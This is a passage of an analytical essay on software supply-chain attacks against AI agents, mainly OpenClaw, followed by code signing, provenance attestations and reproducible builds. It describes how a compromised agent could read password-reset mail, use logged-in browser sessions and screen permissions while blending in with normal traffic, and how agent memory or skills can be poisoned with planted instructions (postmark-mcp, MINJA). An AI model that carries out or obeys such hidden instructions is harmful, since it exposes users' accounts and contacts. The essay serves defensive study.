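A member of the Nx community reported suspicious behaviour about two hours after the first malicious release. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity* that the Nx team then saw that the packages lacked the provenance attestation its pipeline would have added. He says the packages were available for four hours. Kurmi says just over five, although in Kurmi's timeline npm removed the main versions after 4 hours and 12 minutes, and Nx cut off the compromised account 68 minutes later.

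The Nx attack therefore supports the objection, at least for coding agents in 2025. The attacker did most of the damage with simple code that read well-known files. Models have improved a lot since then, which could make them better at searching for secrets or more reliable at refusing. The attacker also used the AI tools only to find files, and did not try to use them to send email or control a browser.

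### Many logins in one place

The tokens that OpenClaw stores for outside services include OAuth access tokens and refresh tokens. An access token usually expires quickly, but a refresh token can obtain new ones, sometimes for months. Huang reviewed the code in February 2026 and found channel credentials in unencrypted files (*OpenClaw Threat Model*, 2026). OpenClaw has since moved some of its data into databases, which a program running as the user can still open.

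Other agent tools collect credentials in the same way. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets exposed in MCP configuration files. Stolen tokens can also remain useful for some time. Wiz found that almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories containing them.

Installing an agent makes every other package on the computer more dangerous, because a compromised library can read the agent's tokens too. Access to those tokens therefore doesn't make a compromised agent worse than a compromised library on the same computer.

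### Why the mailbox matters most

Most websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent by email. An attacker who controls a mailbox can request the link, choose a new password and delete the message, even if the old password was never stored on the compromised computer. The attacker can also learn which accounts the owner has from old receipts and newsletters.

An attacker with access to a mailbox can reset the passwords of most accounts registered to its address, whereas a stolen password usually opens one account, or a few if the owner has reused it. If a site emails its one-time login codes, the attacker gets the second factor too. An authenticator app or hardware key would still block the attacker, unless the site lets people replace a lost one by email.

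An agent that tidies an inbox has the access a password-reset attack needs, since it can read new messages and delete them. An ordinary package could do the same with the agent's stored token, but its author would have to write code for each email provider, while the agent already has working tools and only needs instructions. This is an inference from how password resets work. The closest documented case, postmark-mcp, involved outgoing mail.

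### How a browser session avoids the second factor

After a website checks a user's password and any second factor, it gives the browser a session cookie. The browser sends the cookie with each later request, and the site accepts it as proof that the user has logged in. An attacker who copies the cookie to another computer can often use the account without the password or second factor until the session ends. Huang lists the cookies in OpenClaw's browser profiles as a possible route to account takeover.

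An attacker who controls the agent may not need to copy any credentials. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that the model can use any account its browser profile is logged in to. The requests would come from the user's own computer and internet address, so a site that checks for unfamiliar devices would probably not flag them. Some sites require the second factor again before a payment or password change, which would limit the damage.

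How much the agent can reach depends on which browser it uses. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes three options:

- The default is a separate browser, isolated from the one the user normally uses. On a Mac, the user can choose to copy cookies into a browser of this kind from their own Chrome.
- The `user` profile controls the user's own Chrome, but someone at the computer has to approve the first connection.
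- The `chrome` profile also controls the user's own Chrome, through an extension that does not show this prompt. It is meant for people who send requests from their phone while nobody is at the computer.

With the last option, hostile code inside the agent could also use the browser while the user was away. When a user connects the extension to a personal browser, OpenClaw recommends giving it access to all ordinary tabs, although the user can limit it to selected ones.

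Ordinary malware also steals sessions. The stealer in the ClawHavoc campaign, for example, copied browser data from Macs without help from an agent. A compromised agent lets an attacker use a session in the victim's own browser, without copying it elsewhere.

### Permissions the user has already granted

macOS requires separate permission for a program to record the screen, use the camera or control other apps by clicking and typing, which Apple calls Accessibility. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions* explains that the system ties each grant to an app's signature, identifier and location on disk. A compression library that someone runs from Terminal does not get the permissions they gave the OpenClaw app. This is the clearest case in which a compromised agent can reach something that most other packages can't.

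According to OpenClaw's *macOS app*, the Mac app holds these permissions and makes the camera, screen recording and other features available to the agent. Hostile code in the Gateway could presumably request a screenshot the way the agent does, using a permission the user granted months earlier. It would have more trouble turning on a feature the user had left off, because enabling camera access, computer control or cookie copying opens a confirmation window with "Cancel" already selected.

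OpenClaw runs on Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser and appears on the Mac as `node`. If the user grants the Accessibility permission to `node` instead of to the OpenClaw app, any ordinary JavaScript package that runs through the same copy of `node` may be able to control the screen too.

### A process that waits for commands

Malware usually has to set up its own way to stay on a computer and receive orders, which leaves signs such as a new startup file or connections to an unknown server. OpenClaw already runs in the background and takes instructions through chat apps. An attacker who changed it could use those features and leave fewer signs.

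The default settings restrict outsiders. OpenClaw's *Security* states that on an ordinary computer the Gateway accepts only local connections, and that most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. A hostile update would already be inside these protections and could remove them. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can also send messages across conversations and chat services, so a compromised agent could write to the user's contacts on several services. The settings are public, but how an attack like this would use them is an inference.

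### When theft looks like ordinary work

The Nx malware stood out because it sent requests to GitHub's API, which installing a package should not involve. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, ran one of the malicious versions under its monitoring tool, which flagged the requests as abnormal. A personal agent's normal activity has few such limits. In a single day it may read hundreds of emails, open unfamiliar websites and send private text to a model provider. Huang noted in February that OpenClaw had no way to detect unusual behaviour while it was running.

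The postmark-mcp case shows how small a theft of this kind can be. Postmark, a service businesses use to send email, had an MCP server on GitHub that let an agent send messages through a Postmark account, but had not published it on npm. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer called phanpak copied the code and uploaded it to npm as `postmark-mcp` on 15 September 2025.

The first 15 versions were harmless. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email the agent sent through the server. The developer got a copy of each email, and the other recipients couldn't see the added address. The emails still arrived, so the agent would have had no sign of a problem. The attack didn't need to steal a password or contact an unusual server from the victim's computer, because Postmark delivered the extra copies.

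Koi found the change when its scanner flagged the new version's behaviour. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, which did not help people who had already installed it. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September, so the harmless versions lasted about two days, although Koi's account describes a tool that people had come to trust over months. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September.

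Nobody knows how much email the developer received. The package had 1,643 downloads. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 messages leaked each day, based on guesses that a fifth of weekly downloads were in use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi and ThaiCERT both say the copied mail included password resets. These would have been addressed to a business's customers, whose accounts could then be at risk even though the customers had installed nothing. But most businesses probably send resets from their website's own code, which the malicious server did not touch.

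An ordinary email library could have contained the same line, but the agent makes it easier to miss because the user asks for an email and is told it was sent, often without seeing the finished message.

### Memory and less technical users

An attacker could also plant instructions in the agent's memory. Palo Alto Networks argues that an attacker could split an instruction across several harmless-looking messages, which the agent would save and act on weeks later, but it gives no example of this happening. A hostile update could also write instructions to the memory before the user removed the update. A clean version of the program might then load those instructions, and a malware scan would find only notes.

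Laboratory results make this plausible. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an experiment called MINJA, in which attackers who could only send ordinary queries planted entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. That figure measures how often the entry got into memory, which is easier than making the agent act on it later. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that carry over between sessions, so there is little basis for estimating how often they would succeed.

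The last proposed difference concerns the users. OpenClaw's developers have made it easier to install, and their example of a parent who wants homework reminders suggests an audience beyond programmers. But they have not shown how many users are programmers, and Antiy CERT described many early users as engineers. Technical skill did not help the Nx victims much. Wiz contacted more than 50 affected organisations, most of which had not known about the attack. The parent would probably do no better, but is unlikely to have publishing tokens that an attacker could use to spread the malware to other packages.

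### The same update in three programs

Suppose a Mac has a compression library, a command-line developer tool and OpenClaw installed. The owner has connected a mailbox to OpenClaw, let it control their own Chrome through the extension, and allowed it to record the screen. An attacker puts a malicious update into one of the three programs. Whichever program it is, the update copies any credentials it can find, then waits for commands.

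| | Compression library | Command-line developer tool | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | When another program loads it | During installation or when the user runs it | Continuously |
| Files and stored tokens | Whatever the program that loads it can read | Most of the user's files, including `~/.openclaw` | Most of the user's files, including `~/.openclaw` |
| Folders protected by macOS | Those open to the app responsible for the program | Those open to Terminal | Those open to the process running the agent |
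| Email and websites | Through copied tokens or cookies | Through copied tokens or cookies | Also directly, with the agent's own tools |
| Screen recording | Usually none | None, unless Terminal or `node` has permission | Available, because the user allowed it |
| What might reveal it | Any internet connection, or a slow or crashing program | Unexpected connections, new files or a release missing from the project's pipeline | An odd sent message, a login alert or a comparison of the code with the last version |

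The first half of the attack works almost equally well in all three, provided that an ordinary program without a sandbox loads the library, and the attacker could have the same tokens within minutes. In the second half, an attacker using the compression library would have to add code to read the mail and receive commands, and the library has no reason to use the internet at all. The developer tool has more reasons to go online, but it may stop running when its task ends. The agent can begin reading password-reset emails immediately, and its traffic would look much as it did the day before.

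On this Mac, the agent is the worst of the three programs to have compromised, mainly because the theft would be quicker and harder to notice. Screen recording is the only item in the table that the other two programs normally couldn't reach. The order could be different on another machine. For example, the XZ backdoor in a compression library could have given an attacker control of Linux servers, which would have been much more valuable than a personal agent with access to one family's email.

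## Code signing and provenance

Traffic from a hostile update running inside an agent can look like ordinary work, so users are better off rejecting the update before installation. Code signing is one way to do that. A developer or build pipeline attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, and anyone who downloads the file can check which key or identity was used to sign it.

### What a signature proves

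A signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a package, the signer computes a hash of its contents and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one byte of the package has changed.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed those exact bytes. The bytes may still be harmful or differ from the public source code, and the signer may have stolen the key. Jia Tan's signatures on the backdoored XZ releases were genuine, and the new owner of event-stream could also have validly signed the compromised version 3.3.6.

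Users also need to know whose signature to expect. PyPI used to accept PGP signatures, which authors made with keys they managed themselves. PyPI (2024) reviewed the old signatures and found many that neither the registry nor its users could verify. It no longer supports them (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024). GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) also argues against such keys because attackers can steal and use them, and because a signature made with one doesn't link the package to its source code.

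In a dependency confusion attack, the package in the public registry could carry a valid signature from the attacker. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that most signing schemes identify who built a package. Of the package systems it surveys, only NuGet and Hex can also prove which registry distributed a package.

### Signing without a stored key

npm and PyPI now use "keyless" signing, through a public service called Sigstore. The name is a little misleading, because there is still a key, but it exists only briefly. A release job on GitHub Actions would sign a package like this:

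1. The job requests an identity token from GitHub. The token is a signed statement of which repository, workflow file and branch or tag the job is running from.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, along with the token.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires within minutes.
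4. The job signs the package's hash and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore enters the event in a public log. Users can later confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, and a project can search the log for signatures it did not make.

The user then checks for a readable identity, such as a named workflow in a named repository, instead of a long key number. PyPI's *Attestation internals* compares this to knowing that Alice signed a file, whereas the older method would show only that key 0x1234 signed it.

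The project no longer has to protect a long-lived signing key, but anyone who can run code in the release job may be able to obtain a certificate in the project's name.

### Provenance attestations and trusted publishing

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source commit and pipeline run produced a package. A user who finds something odd in the package can look up the code and build instructions that supposedly produced it. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee a package is free of malicious code.

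If Linux distributions had accepted only release archives with provenance from a public pipeline, Jia Tan would have had to put the backdoor's trigger in the repository or the build instructions, where other people could have seen it. They might still have overlooked it, as they overlooked the typo that disabled Landlock.

Trusted publishing relies on the same kind of identity token. The project tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package, and the registry issues a short-lived upload credential only to that workflow. npm made trusted publishing generally available in July 2025 and automatically creates a provenance attestation for each package published this way, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). On PyPI, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub release action also produce attestations by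 default, according to Sigstore.

### When a missing attestation is a clue

Someone who steals a publishing token can upload a package, but generally can't produce an attestation from the project's own pipeline. The Nx team saw that the malicious versions of its packages lacked the usual provenance. A missing attestation is a sign of compromise only if the project was publishing attestations before the attack.

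In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials. The affected package had published attestations before the attack in only five cases. LiteLLM had not, so the lack of attestations on the attackers' versions was no change from earlier releases.

Cline may have been in the same position. It says that versions from 2.4.0 onwards "now include" attestations, which suggests that earlier ones did not. But its production releases normally came from a workflow run, and version 2.3.0 did not. After the attack, Cline matched every version of its editor extension to a Git tag and an authorised run, and compared its npm packages with the source code file by file. At least one malicious version of Microsoft's agent-framework, 1.26.1, would also have failed a comparison with the project's GitHub releases.

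On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests. Axios had already used trusted publishing for some releases, and Santos-Grueiro treats the malicious versions as a visible drop from that standard. Adventures in Nodeland argues that trusted publishing would have confirmed the malicious release as the maintainer's own work. That argument holds for a more careful attacker, who could use the npm account to register their own repository as the trusted publisher and produce valid attestations from there.

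Adventures in Nodeland reports that one of the malicious axios versions got into the pipeline OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. Apple's signing certificates last for years, so an attacker who copied OpenAI's could sign their own software as the company's until Apple revoked the certificate.

### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious TanStack packages with valid attestations. TanStack is a group of open-source libraries for building web applications. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a post by SLSA, the project that defines security levels for build systems, describes the attack. The name comes from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025.

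The attackers started with a workflow that measured the size of TanStack's code. The workflow ran code from strangers' pull requests with the repository's privileges, so the attackers only had to open one. Their code put hostile files in the shared cache, exploiting the same weakness that exposed Cline's release secrets. When the release workflow loaded the cache, the hostile code searched the memory of the program running the job, found the identity token and used it to publish directly to npm.

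Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). GitLab reports that the packages contained a worm that stole credentials. The worm went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

Each attestation correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the main branch. A user who checked all three would have accepted the package. The attackers didn't need the stored token that trusted publishing had removed, because their code was running in the job that could request a new credential.

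Both workflow runs failed because a test step had caught a problem, yet npm received new packages during them. This mismatch was the one visible sign of trouble. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check for this.

In a second case, on 1 June, an attacker published 96 malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages, all with valid provenance. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) explains that npm ties trusted publishing to a repository and a workflow's file name, but not to a branch. The attacker created short-lived branches in three Red Hat repositories and rewrote the trusted workflow on each to publish a worm. The provenance certificate names the branch, so anyone who accepted only releases from the main branch could probably have rejected these, unlike the TanStack releases.

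Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious npm versions that attackers had published through projects' own trusted publishers by late September 2026. That count is probably too low, because the TanStack and Red Hat attacks alone add up to 180.

### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its build levels describe how far someone can rely on a package's provenance:

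- **Build Level 1** requires provenance to exist, but the developer could have made it up.
- **Build Level 2** requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the provenance. A stranger can't forge a link to someone else's repository.
- **Build Level 3** also requires the service to keep builds from interfering with each other and to keep its signing credentials out of their reach.

According to the SLSA project, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, so several reports were wrong to say that the malicious TanStack packages had Level 3 attestations. A Level 3 build service must prevent one build from poisoning another's cache, a protection that would have stopped this attack. Projects on GitHub can work towards Level 3 by building through a shared workflow that they don't write themselves, but they then have to trust whoever controls it.

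SLSA Build Level 3 would probably not have stopped the Red Hat attack. The build service ran the altered workflow as written, so isolating the build from others would have made no difference. SLSA version 1.2 has a separate Source Track for this kind of problem. It records whether a commit passed the required review and whether the project had protected the branch. Consumers could then require evidence about both the source and the build before accepting a package.

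A strict review requirement would also have made XZ harder to attack, because Jia Tan would have needed another person to approve the changes. That protection would have depended on Collin or another reviewer recognising the hostile files.

### How many packages have attestations

In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation and over 20% of file uploads used trusted publishing, according to PyPI (2025). More than 50,000 projects had adopted trusted publishing by the end of the year.

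On npm, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Both samples included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excluded most abandoned software. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu et al., 2026) examined the latest version of packages on npm, PyPI and two other registries and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. Popular, active projects are much more likely to have attestations than the many small, less popular packages, and an agent framework may depend on both.

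### Who checks them

PyPI checks that an attestation is valid before accepting it, which prevents the problem it had with PGP. But that check doesn't help when an attacker uploads a package with no attestation. The user's installer would have to detect that it was missing.

As of May 2026, neither of the two main Python installers, pip and uv, verified attestations automatically, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. Trail of Bits was working on a way to add the check to pip but had not released it.

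Python's newer lock file format, `pylock.toml`, can record which identity published each package. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, a post by the format's author, argues that this would help people spot a malicious release uploaded directly to PyPI. When a developer updated to that release, the recorded identity would disappear from the lock file. But a reviewer would have to notice a few missing lines and know what they meant.

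An installer that enforced such a check would need the expected publisher's identity. *Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, a discussion among Python developers, includes a proposal to let users name the publisher in the install command. That would be quite safe for people who know the right name, but most people installing an agent probably don't know who publishes its dependencies.

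npm's own installer does not appear to reject packages whose attestations have disappeared. pnpm, a popular alternative, has had an optional rule for this since November 2025. It compares each version with the package's earlier releases and refuses to install one with weaker evidence. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on.

### What pnpm's rule blocks and misses

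Honest maintainers sometimes publish releases without attestations, and pnpm's rule blocks those releases too. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of a sample of 997 recently updated packages.

A single security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In June 2023 the maintainers of semver, a library that compares version numbers, fixed a vulnerability and published the fixed version with provenance. A month later, one of them made the same fix for an older series and published it by hand as version 6.3.1. Under its rule, pnpm blocks this version as a "possible package takeover", along with any package that requires it. Nearly a thousand repositories that use the rule have added an exception for 6.3.1.

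The benefits are also limited. Of 1,654 npm packages compromised since April 2023, only 17.5% had published provenance or used trusted publishing beforehand. This figure is very uncertain (95% interval 6.5% to 43.9%) because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages.

The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases in the 12 reconstructed attacks. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it. pnpm checks whether a release has provenance, but not whether the provenance names the right repository, so in most of these cases an attacker could have passed the check by building the package in their own repository.

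A missing attestation is harder to interpret when a project publishes attestations for only some of its releases. LiteLLM began publishing them after it was attacked, but not for every release. When Santos-Grueiro applied the same rule to LiteLLM's history, the rule flagged 56 legitimate versions that lacked attestations.

A stricter installer could also store the full identity that signed earlier releases, including the branch or tag, and raise an alert when it changes. This would have caught the Red Hat attack, since the malicious branches were new. But many projects sign each release from a new tag, which would also raise an alert. Of the packages with at least two keyless signatures, 75.8% would have triggered at least one alert. Ignoring the branch and tag reduces this to 13.9%, but would miss the Red Hat attack. A reasonable compromise is to accept any tag but raise an alert for an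 unfamiliar branch. In one of the samples, this reduced alerts from 690 to 232.

### The case for signing anyway

Supporters of trusted publishing can accept most of these criticisms. They only need to show that the new system gives attackers fewer options and investigators more evidence, not that signed packages are safe.

Attackers can't steal a token from a project that doesn't have one. Of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, attackers published 20 using only a stolen token. All 20 would have failed if the packages had been set to refuse tokens. The other 21 came from hijacked accounts, and this setting would not have stopped them.

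A project can adopt trusted publishing and still accept uploads made with tokens. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* gave this as a reason trusted publishing was not ready for critical projects. It added that someone who took over an account could turn trusted publishing off. npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, now let projects block token uploads, which fixes the first problem but not the second.

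npm introduced another safeguard in May 2026, called staged publishing. The pipeline uploads a finished package to a queue, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it, as The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes. If TanStack had limited its pipeline to staging releases, the 84 malicious versions would have had to wait for a person. Someone who saw dozens of unexpected releases would probably have refused them, though a maintainer might approve a single well-timed one out of habit.

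Registries can also limit what an attacker can do with a stolen credential. PyPI now refuses to add new files to a release more than 14 days old, so an attacker can't add malware to a version that people have trusted for years. Larson, who works on security for PyPI, knew of no attack that had used this method.

Provenance records can also help responders investigate a compromise. The attackers who compromised Ultralytics published two versions through its own workflow and two more with an old token that nobody had revoked. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could audit the malicious activity during the attack because the project used trusted publishing and attestations. They could trace releases to particular workflow runs and identify uploads that had no such link.

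Provenance attestations help mostly after an attack has begun. They identify the build pipeline but not who hijacked it. TanStack's attestations led investigators to the compromised workflow, but its users still had to replace their stolen passwords.

### How OpenClaw signs its releases

OpenClaw has adopted most of these measures for its core. The project says its foundation signs and publishes releases under the foundation's own identity, with npm provenance and further attestations for the released files. According to its release policy, the publishing workflow verifies the signature on a release's Git tag before downloading the code, and rejects unsigned tags. Nobody can replace a published version, so even a correction gets a new version number.

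For official npm plugins, the pipeline tests the finished package files and then publishes those same files. This should help against an attack like the one on TanStack, because a job that only uploads finished files has less need to load a shared cache or run other people's code.

The signature covers only what OpenClaw publishes, not the dependencies that npm selects at install time. Those dependencies have their own publishers and often no attestation. OpenClaw's release process stops if it finds known malware among the dependencies, but it can't check versions published after the release.

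OpenClaw could install plugin archives from ClawHub without checking them against their expected hashes, according to OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026). The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.4.8.

Skills have less protection. Bhardwaj (2026) notes in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that, in February 2026, publishers didn't have to sign a skill or declare what it could do. OpenClaw now has a command, `openclaw skills verify`, that fetches ClawHub's verification record for an installed skill. However, OpenClaw says the command doesn't hash the files on the user's computer. If malware edited the skill after installation, the command could still return a passing result for the version ClawHub had checked.

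### Does signing a skill help?

Publisher signatures would be most useful against poisoned updates. If an attacker took over a publisher's ClawHub account but not the pipeline that signed the skills, a missing signature might warn users. Signatures would have helped much less against ClawHavoc, because the attackers uploaded skills under their own accounts and could have signed every one.

The effects of plain-language instructions are also generally harder for a reviewer to predict than those of ordinary programs. A program usually does the same thing on every compatible computer, but the effect of a skill depends on the model that reads it, the rest of the conversation and the tools available. OpenClaw users choose their own models, and a provider can change a model while the skill stays the same.

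In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, attacks that relied on instructions to the model failed more often than attacks that relied on code. A reviewer who saw an instruction-based attack fail might have concluded that the skill was harmless, but the same attack might have worked on a user with a different model. The skill's signature would be valid whether the attack worked or failed.

A signed statement of how someone tested the skill might be more useful. SLSA describes attestations for code reviews and vulnerability scans, which could accompany a package's provenance. An equivalent for skills could record the exact skill version, the model, the tools the model had and what it did with them. Users would then know which tests applied to their own setup, although they would need new tests whenever the model changed.

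Even that would not cover a skill that loads its instructions from elsewhere. The publisher of `money-radar`, for example, could have signed the skill once and kept changing its financial recommendations without invalidating the signature.

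## Reproducible builds

A signature shows who approved a package, but not whether the package matches the public source code on GitHub. If the build is reproducible, outsiders can check this by rebuilding the package from that source and comparing the two copies.

According to the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. The environment includes the versions of compilers and other tools, and sometimes settings such as the computer's language. Builders who don't know or trust each other can then compare hashes. If the hashes match, an attacker who tampered with one build must have tampered with the others in exactly the same way.

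### How a timestamp breaks a build

Suppose a build script records when it ran:

```
date -u +%FT%TZ > build-time.txt
```

If a build script records the build time in the package, two people who run it at 14:02 and 14:07 will get packages with different hashes, even though the program is the same. Someone comparing only the hashes can't tell whether the difference comes from the timestamp or from a backdoor.

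The usual fix is to take the time from the source code instead of the clock. By convention, build tools look for it in a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which holds a number of seconds since the start of 1970. Each builder sets the variable to the time of the source commit, and the script becomes:

```
date -u -d "@$SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH" +%FT%TZ > build-time.txt
```

If the value is 1767225600, everyone's file contains the same timestamp, midnight on 1 January 2026. Archive formats also store a modification time for each file, so the packaging tool has to use the fixed time too.

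Builds can also differ because of file order, folder names, random numbers or tool versions. Solarin and colleagues give the example of tidesurf, a Python package whose developers built version 0.2.1 with version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython. The source code did not specify a Cython version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different code.

### How rebuilding differs from signing

Rebuilding a package from source shows whether the two match, regardless of who published the package. Anyone who tried to rebuild the malicious LiteLLM versions from the project's main branch would have got a different package, even if the attackers had also stolen a signing key.

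A rebuild would probably have exposed the TanStack attack as well, despite the valid attestations, because a clean machine building from the same commit would not have had the poisoned cache.

It is less clear whether a reproducible build would have caught the Red Hat attack, because the attacker rewrote the release workflow. Rerunning that workflow might have reproduced the worm. Solarin and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring each project's own workflow and using the registry's standard packaging commands, such as `npm pack`. However, their method can fail on legitimate packages with unusual build steps.

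A match also doesn't identify the publisher. An attacker could publish a package under a lookalike name and put its hostile source code on GitHub, and anyone could reproduce the package from it. Users still need some way to check whose package they have.

### Would it have caught the XZ backdoor?

Rebuilding XZ from its release archive would not have exposed the backdoor, because the archive already contained Jia Tan's altered build script. Anyone who built from it under the same conditions would have produced the same backdoored library. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that a reproducible build doesn't help if it begins with a compromised archive.

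Comparing the archive with the Git repository would have shown a difference, because `build-to-host.m4` was only in the archive. But many legitimate archives also contain files that Git lacks, such as manuals and ready-made configuration scripts. Malka (2025) argues in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that this makes direct comparison of sources work poorly in practice. The altered script also looked ordinary, with plausible comments and a version number that Jia Tan had changed from 3 to 30. The binary test files that held the rest of the attack would not have shown up as a difference, since they were in Git too.

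Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, proposed comparing the finished programs instead. He built XZ once from the maintainer's archive and once from the archive GitHub generates from the repository. With a clean version of XZ, the two copies of the liblzma library were identical, so the extra files in the maintainer's archive did not affect it.

Malka then tried the backdoored version 5.6.1, and the two copies were identical again. The hidden code had stayed out of the library because NixOS builds neither Debian nor RPM packages. When he set a variable that made the build look like an RPM build, the copy from the maintainer's archive was 48 KB larger than the other and contained a function known to belong to the backdoor.

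So Malka's method would have missed the backdoor in normal NixOS builds. On Debian or Fedora, where the backdoor was active, the same comparison would probably have raised an alarm. But few Debian packages came straight from Git at the time. Lins and colleagues examined 61 packages that popular Debian server software depends on, and only 10 used an automatically generated archive.

Some Debian contributors doubted that switching to Git would have helped. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that the attacker would have put the script in Git as well. Another contributor replied that more developers build and test from the Git repository, which might have made the script easier to notice. Jia Tan kept the script out of Git, which suggests that the attacker saw some benefit in doing so.

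Researchers have proposed other ways to block this kind of attack:

- PostgreSQL's developers make their release archive reproducible, so anyone can confirm that it came from the repository.
- Lins and colleagues suggest storing the commands that generate test files instead of unexplained binary files.
- *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that isolates the phases of a build from each other, which kept the backdoor out of liblzma.

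### How much software can outsiders rebuild?

Linux distributions do best at reproducibility because they build packages on their own machines and record the build environment. Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages from its testing branch if its checkers can't reproduce them, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026). It also blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Machine Herald's *Debian Starts Blocking Non-Reproducible Packages From Testing* (2026), an article credited to an AI model, reports that 98.29% of architecture-independent packages already passed. These packages are easier to reproduce because they contain no code compiled for a particular type of processor.

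Paul Gevers of the release team wrote in a follow-up, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), that Debian would allow exceptions. He also distinguished between Debian's two testing services. One is a stress test, while the other uses the recorded build environment to reproduce the packages Debian ships. The second is easier to pass, but it is the one that matters to users. Neither test would necessarily have stopped the XZ backdoor. Malka found the XZ package reproducible in all 17 snapshots of the NixOS package collection that he sampled from 2017 to 2023.

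Nix, the package system behind NixOS, also specifies each build in detail. Reproducible Builds (2026) cites research that found over 90% of more than 80,000 Nix packages reproducible. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports that over 99.6% of old package versions from 2017 to 2023 still built successfully, though not always identically.

On npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages however they like and upload the results. Anyone trying to reproduce a package has to work out which commit, tools and commands the maintainers used.

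| Study | Packages or releases | Rebuilt | Matched, of those rebuilt | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues, npm without attestations | 4,500 | 50.9% | 52.9% | Same code, ignoring harmless metadata |
| Solarin and colleagues, npm with attestations | 4,500 | 72.4% | 73.2% | Same code, ignoring harmless metadata |
| Solarin and colleagues, PyPI without attestations | 4,500 | 49.1% | 64.6% | Same code, ignoring harmless metadata |
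| Dietrich and White, popular PyPI releases, using Macaron | 10,449 | 68.0% | 15.4% | Identical bytes |
| Dietrich and White, popular PyPI releases, using OSS Rebuild | 10,449 | 56.5% | 19.1% | Identical bytes |

For packages without attestations, Solarin and colleagues could verify about 27% of their npm sample and 32% of their PyPI sample. The share across each full registry is probably lower, because the samples left out packages with no link to a public repository. For the packages they tested, the figures are a minimum, since a better tool might work out how to build more of them.

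The byte-for-byte results come from *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026), which tested only packages without compiled components. Most mismatches in the study were harmless. Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores differences such as comments, line endings and the name of the build tool. Among rebuilds whose source code matched the published package, the program accepted 60.2% of those made with Oracle's Macaron and 78.9% of those made with Google's OSS Rebuild.

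Finding the right source commit is often the hardest part. Rebuilders usually look for a Git tag with the package's version number, but Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of 2,984 popular PyPI packages in which this approach failed for 15%. An attestation can also point to the wrong commit. For freezegun 1.5.2, a Python testing tool, the attestation named the commit that started the release job, but the job then changed the version number, so Macaron followed the attestation and built version 1.5.1.

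Rebuilds matched the published package more often when the package had attestations, but mainly because the developers of those packages had better build habits. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the information in the attestations, that information raised the match rate by only 1.5 percentage points on npm and 3.6 on PyPI.

### OSS Rebuild and similar services

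Google launched OSS Rebuild in July 2025 to check packages without waiting for maintainers to change how they work. Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, describes the process:

1. The service works out a likely way to build the package, using automated rules.
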